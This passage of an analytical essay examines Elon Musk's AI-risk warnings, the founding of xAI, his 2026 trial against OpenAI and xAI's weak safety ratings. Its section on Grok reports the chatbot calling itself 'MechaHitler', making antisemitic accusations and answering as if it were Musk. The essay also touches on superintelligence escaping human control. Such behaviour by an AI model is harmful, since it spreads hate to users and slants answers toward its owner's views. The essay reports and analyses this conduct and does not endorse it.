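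Musk doubts that AI can be kept obedient. He told Patel that if machine intelligence came to exceed biological intelligence a million times over, it would be foolish to assume that people could keep control of it. He told The Economist the same in July 2026, again using chimpanzees as the illustration. This is a marked change of tone from April 2023, when he told Carlson that the big question was whether humanity would control its own future. If his doubt is justified, the values people leave in AI matter more than any off switch, and he is right to look for a goal that would be safe without supervision.

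Alexander's advice is still better for the years before that point. Developers make mistakes about an AI's aims, and they need a period in which it will let them correct those mistakes. When Musk argues that trying is better than not trying, he compares curiosity with doing nothing, but the real alternative is to try something that people can undo. There would be little to gain from waiting only if people lost the ability to correct AI almost at once, and in July 2023 Musk himself expected AGI to arrive gradually.

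He does not seem to regard the plan as a guarantee. Around the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would "most likely" be good for humanity and that he would want to be there to see it even if it was not (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

### Grok's record

Grok, the chatbot that was supposed to put truth first, had its best-known failure the same week. After xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations on X.

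Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". But according to Yudkowsky and Soares, he also complained that he had tried to fix Grok by changing its instructions, and that the problem was in the foundation model. Bad instructions may have triggered Grok's antisemitism, but they contained none, so it must have come from the training data or the posts Grok was reading. Musk's next idea was to train new versions on data from which xAI had removed the objectionable material.

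In the everyday senses of truth, Grok was neither accurate nor politically neutral in this episode. Whether it was dishonest is harder to say, because it is unclear whether a model that echoes its users has a belief to misreport. Grok also sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and xAI eventually had to instruct it not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. This gives some support to Etzioni's 2023 jibe, although xAI did not want the behaviour and tried to stop it. One dramatic episode is weak evidence of how often Grok is wrong on ordinary questions, or whether it is more biased than its rivals.

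The episode bears only on the first premise of the safety claim. xAI wanted a candid, well-informed assistant and wrote an instruction to that effect, but it got something else. Alexander had described this kind of gap between intention and result. If a company cannot reliably control its chatbot's answers about politics, it has little reason to be confident that it can set the ultimate goal of a superintelligence.

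Grok's behaviour cannot show whether a truly curious superintelligence would find people interesting, or how it would treat them. Grok in 2025 had no power over anyone's survival, and nothing suggests that it cared about understanding the universe. Consistently good behaviour would not have proved Musk right either. An AI that loved truth would give accurate and even-handed answers, but so would one that had merely learned that such answers earn rewards.

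## Whether the warnings fit with founding xAI

Musk registered an AI company 13 days before the date on the letter that asked AI laboratories to pause. OpenAI's lawyers questioned him under oath about the letter and the company in 2026. He says in his defence that he wanted a pause but did not think one was realistic, so he built his own laboratory as the next best thing.

### What came first

On 18 February 2023, the day after the TruthGPT tweet, Sam Altman texted Musk about his attacks on OpenAI. Altman called Musk his hero and said the attacks hurt. He defended OpenAI's record, saying it had kept Google and everyone else off the path to "unilateral control over AGI". Musk apologized but wrote that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Altman agreed, asked what OpenAI should do differently, and wondered how attacking it on Twitter would help civilization. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate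 of civilization is at stake* (2026) reprints the exchange from the court record, ending with Altman's reply.

Musk was probably recruiting by then. Prakash (2023), in *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the 'woke' A.I. company*, relays a report of 27 February that Musk had been talking to researchers about a laboratory to compete with ChatGPT. He had reportedly picked Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, to lead it. Babuschkin said the work was at an early stage and aimed for better reasoning and factual accuracy.

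*Filing History* (2023), a record from SilverFlume, Nevada's business portal, dates X.AI Corp.'s articles of incorporation to 9 March and lists the company as for-profit. The company authorized the sale of 100 million shares, according to Fox Business.

The filing shows that Musk registered xAI before he signed the letter. The letter refers to GPT-4, which OpenAI released five days after the filing, so he can hardly have signed it before registering the company. Some trial coverage reverses the order. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's live reporting, states that Musk signed the letter shortly before he incorporated xAI.

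Musk already had xAI when he signed the letter calling for a pause, so the letter's failure cannot be what drove him to found the company. He would look better if he had started a competitor only after the laboratories ignored his request. He may have concluded earlier that nobody would pause, which would fit his remark in June that he never expected anyone to agree.

Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project* relays a report that Musk had bought 10,000 graphics processors, the kind of chip that developers use to train large models. The article came out after the letter and gives no purchase date, so it is unclear whether he bought the chips before the letter. It also describes the chips as meant for a Twitter data centre, so they are weak evidence of what xAI was doing in March.

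Musk launched xAI publicly on 12 July. Its website named Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser, according to Fortune (2023). Two days later Musk said the company was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023).

### The case for a third laboratory

On the day xAI launched, Musk said he would "press pause" on digital superintelligence if he could. NBC San Diego reported that this did not seem realistic to him, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way". He also argued that two groups, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with Microsoft, dominated the field, and that a third competitor that cared about safety would lower the risk.

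Musk's wish for a pause is hard to test because he gave up so little by stating it. xAI had no model in March that a pause would have stopped it from training. His claim that a pause was unrealistic is better supported. Many of the letter's critics agreed, including Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI startup Cohere, who called it "not plausibly implementable" (Fortune, 2023). But this difficulty is the collective action problem that Sundar Pichai had described, and adding another laboratory makes it harder to solve.

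Musk's claim that two groups dominated AI fairly described the leaders in 2023, but it left out Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had already founded with safety as its stated purpose. If the world needed a safety-minded third option, Anthropic arguably already was one, and Musk would have had to explain why founding a fourth laboratory was better than supporting Anthropic.

He had made the counterweight argument before. In November 2023, on episode #400 of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he traced OpenAI's founding to a quarrel over AI safety with Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours his own species over a possibly sentient AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that he told the story again at the trial.

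OpenAI is therefore the precedent for xAI, and by Musk's own account it went badly. He helped create OpenAI to make AI safer by offsetting Google, but eight years later he regarded it as part of the danger. In between, he tried to use Tesla instead, writing in an email that he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI as a counterweight to DeepMind and would attempt it through Tesla. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt showed the email in court, according to The Verge's *Musk says xAI probably won’t be the first to get to AGI*.

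xAI did not have the nonprofit structure that was OpenAI's main protection when it started. This weakens the reply Musk can make, that the idea of a counterweight was sound and OpenAI failed because it abandoned its nonprofit mission.

### How a new laboratory could add to the danger

Critics of Musk's position make two complaints. The first is that the letter would have stopped OpenAI and Google from training stronger models while leaving xAI free to hire, buy chips and catch up. The second is that any new laboratory, however good its founder's intentions, gives the existing ones another reason to hurry.

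Whether a third competitor helps depends partly on the danger. More competitors protect against one company controlling AGI and using it to dominate everyone else. Altman's text shows that he and Musk both feared this, though Altman thought OpenAI had already dealt with it. But if the danger is that nobody will be able to control the AI at all, another competitor helps only if it is safer than the others, and it may do harm by leaving everyone less time for testing.

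Suppose the first laboratory to build superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, but xAI would have only a 5% chance. If xAI has a one in ten chance of getting there first, its entry cuts the overall risk from 10% to 9.5%. But if the added competition makes the other laboratories rush, and their risk rises to 11%, the overall risk becomes 10.4%. xAI's entry has then increased the danger, even though xAI is about twice as safe as its rivals. A laboratory that is unlikely to be first can justify its entry this way only if it is very careful or has very little effect on the others' pace. Musk testified in 2026 that xAI would probably not reach AGI first.

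xAI could also help indirectly, by publishing safety research that others adopt or by lobbying for rules that bind everyone. When Fridman asked how xAI would avoid a race, Musk pointed to rules, comparing the regulator to a referee. He then said that xAI's computing power would more than double every couple of months. Just doubling every two months would multiply it by 64 in a year.

### Was Musk sincere?

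Musk was warning about AI in 2014, long before he had an AI company to promote, and his private text to Altman matches what he said in public. Both suggest that his fear is real. So does his support for SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, including xAI. His support for the bill is better evidence than the pause letter, because the pause would have covered only training that xAI could not yet do.

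Musk also had some reason to distrust OpenAI's leaders. In November 2017, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, assured him that it would remain a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote in his private notes that if they turned it into a company three months later, "then it was a lie". *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the notes, which the judge cited when she sent the case to trial.

In cross-examination, Savitt instead suggested that Musk's worries about AI grew whenever someone else was in charge, though he did not dispute that AI is dangerous, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). When Musk testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about that.

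Savitt also asked why Musk had not disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the pause letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, which is accurate but does not answer the question. His plans were not entirely secret, because the press had reported his recruiting in February, but the registration was not yet public. His reply suggests that he gave the letter little weight, which is odd because he had told Altman a month before signing it that civilization was at stake.

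Savitt's suggestion could be true even if Musk's warnings were sincere. Someone who believes that AI could destroy civilization, and who trusts himself more than anyone else to prevent it, will become more alarmed when he loses control of a laboratory and will want to own one. Musk's bids for control of OpenAI in 2017 are as consistent with those beliefs as with ordinary ambition, and nothing he said in court shows which motivated him.

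### Was he consistent?

Founding xAI did not break the terms of the letter, which allowed work on systems up to the level of GPT-4. xAI released the first Grok on 4 November, after a six-month pause starting in March would have ended. It is also consistent to want a rule for everyone while declining to follow it alone. For example, a factory owner can campaign for a carbon tax and keep burning gas until it passes, because stopping alone would lose business to competitors without doing much for the climate.

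Musk's statements about profit are much harder to reconcile with founding xAI. Axios reports that he told the jury the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. He said the builders of AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". When asked about OpenAI's safety procedures, he said a company seeking profit could not be safe. He later acknowledged that xAI is for-profit. It has been since the day he registered it, so by the standard he set for OpenAI, it cannot be safe either.

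*Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that when Savitt asked Musk why he had not started another nonprofit in the eight years since leaving OpenAI, Musk said he thought he had started one with OpenAI "but they stole it". The answer explains why he was angry, but not why xAI had to be a different kind of organization. He could have said that nobody can afford the necessary chips without investors, but OpenAI gave that reason for changing its own structure, so the argument would hardly have helped him against OpenAI.

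There is a similar gap on openness. Musk had long complained that OpenAI stopped publishing its work, and Savitt asked whether xAI had made its advanced versions of Grok open source. "No, but it will," Musk said. He also described xAI as only "technically" a competitor of OpenAI, with a "very small market share", according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand*. In July 2023 he had said it was "definitely" competing. If xAI barely competes, it is a weak counterweight, though it may grow.

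Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers raised the same tension on 30 April, while the lawyers argued over how much the jury should hear about AI safety. She told Musk's side that despite AI's risks he was creating a company "in the exact same space", and added that people did not want to put humanity's future in his hands. She was discussing what evidence to allow and made no finding about his motives. She then told both sides to leave AI's dangers to humanity out of the trial. Lopatto (2026) reports that she also excluded safety details of specific products and allowed only limited questions about profit motives.

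The verdict doesn't settle the matter either, because the jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued after the three-year deadline. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims as untimely (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, 2026, *Live updates*).

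### Did xAI make AI safer?

xAI publishes a safety framework, which four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest comparison do not. In the version of August 2025, xAI (2025) promised to outline "quantitative thresholds" that it might use to manage risk. The current version took effect on 30 June 2026. In it xAI (2026) undertakes to release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", but gives no numerical limit and names nobody who makes the decision. Outsiders therefore have no way of telling whether the company has broken its own rule.

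The company still lists loss of control among four main risks and describes training models against deception and testing AI agents in isolated environments. But its language has moved away from Musk's. In December 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that better hacking ability in a model raises "the risk of a rogue AI". The June text keeps the example but replaces the rogue AI with human attackers who use the model. It also calls exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative". That description is defensible because Musk has never given a precise scenario, but he treated the uncertainty as a reason for alarm.

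The third-option argument needs xAI to be safer than the two groups it was meant to offset. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a direct comparison. Seven outside experts graded companies on a scale where 4.0 is an A:

| Area | xAI | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D- | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | F | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | D | C+ | C |
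| Existential safety | F | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | F | C | C- |
| Information sharing | D | B- | B- |
| Overall score | 0.65 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh of nine, with an F overall. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no data on whether xAI's models could carry out AI research themselves. They also cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexualized images of others, including minors. They noted a gap between Musk's statements and his company's conduct, and made similar criticisms of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

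These grades are limited because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the current framework took effect, and relied mostly on public information. xAI did not answer its survey, for the first time since the index began, so some of the low marks may reflect missing answers more than bad practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Musk is poorly placed to object to this, because he signed the institute's letter. xAI also trailed in the previous edition, in winter 2025, with a D to OpenAI's C+ and Google DeepMind's C.

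The index measures what companies do, not how they affect one another, so it cannot show whether xAI made its rivals hurry. It does weaken the case for the benefit that was supposed to outweigh that harm. In the illustration above, xAI's entry helped only because xAI was the more careful laboratory.

A former employee has given a possible explanation for the poor record. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position, sued xAI and SpaceX on 9 June 2026, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored those instructions. Ba allegedly fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders.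 xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

These are one side's allegations. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, so he has a public position to defend as well as a claim for damages. If Kim is right, Musk wanted a careful laboratory, but the people building Grok did not follow his wishes.
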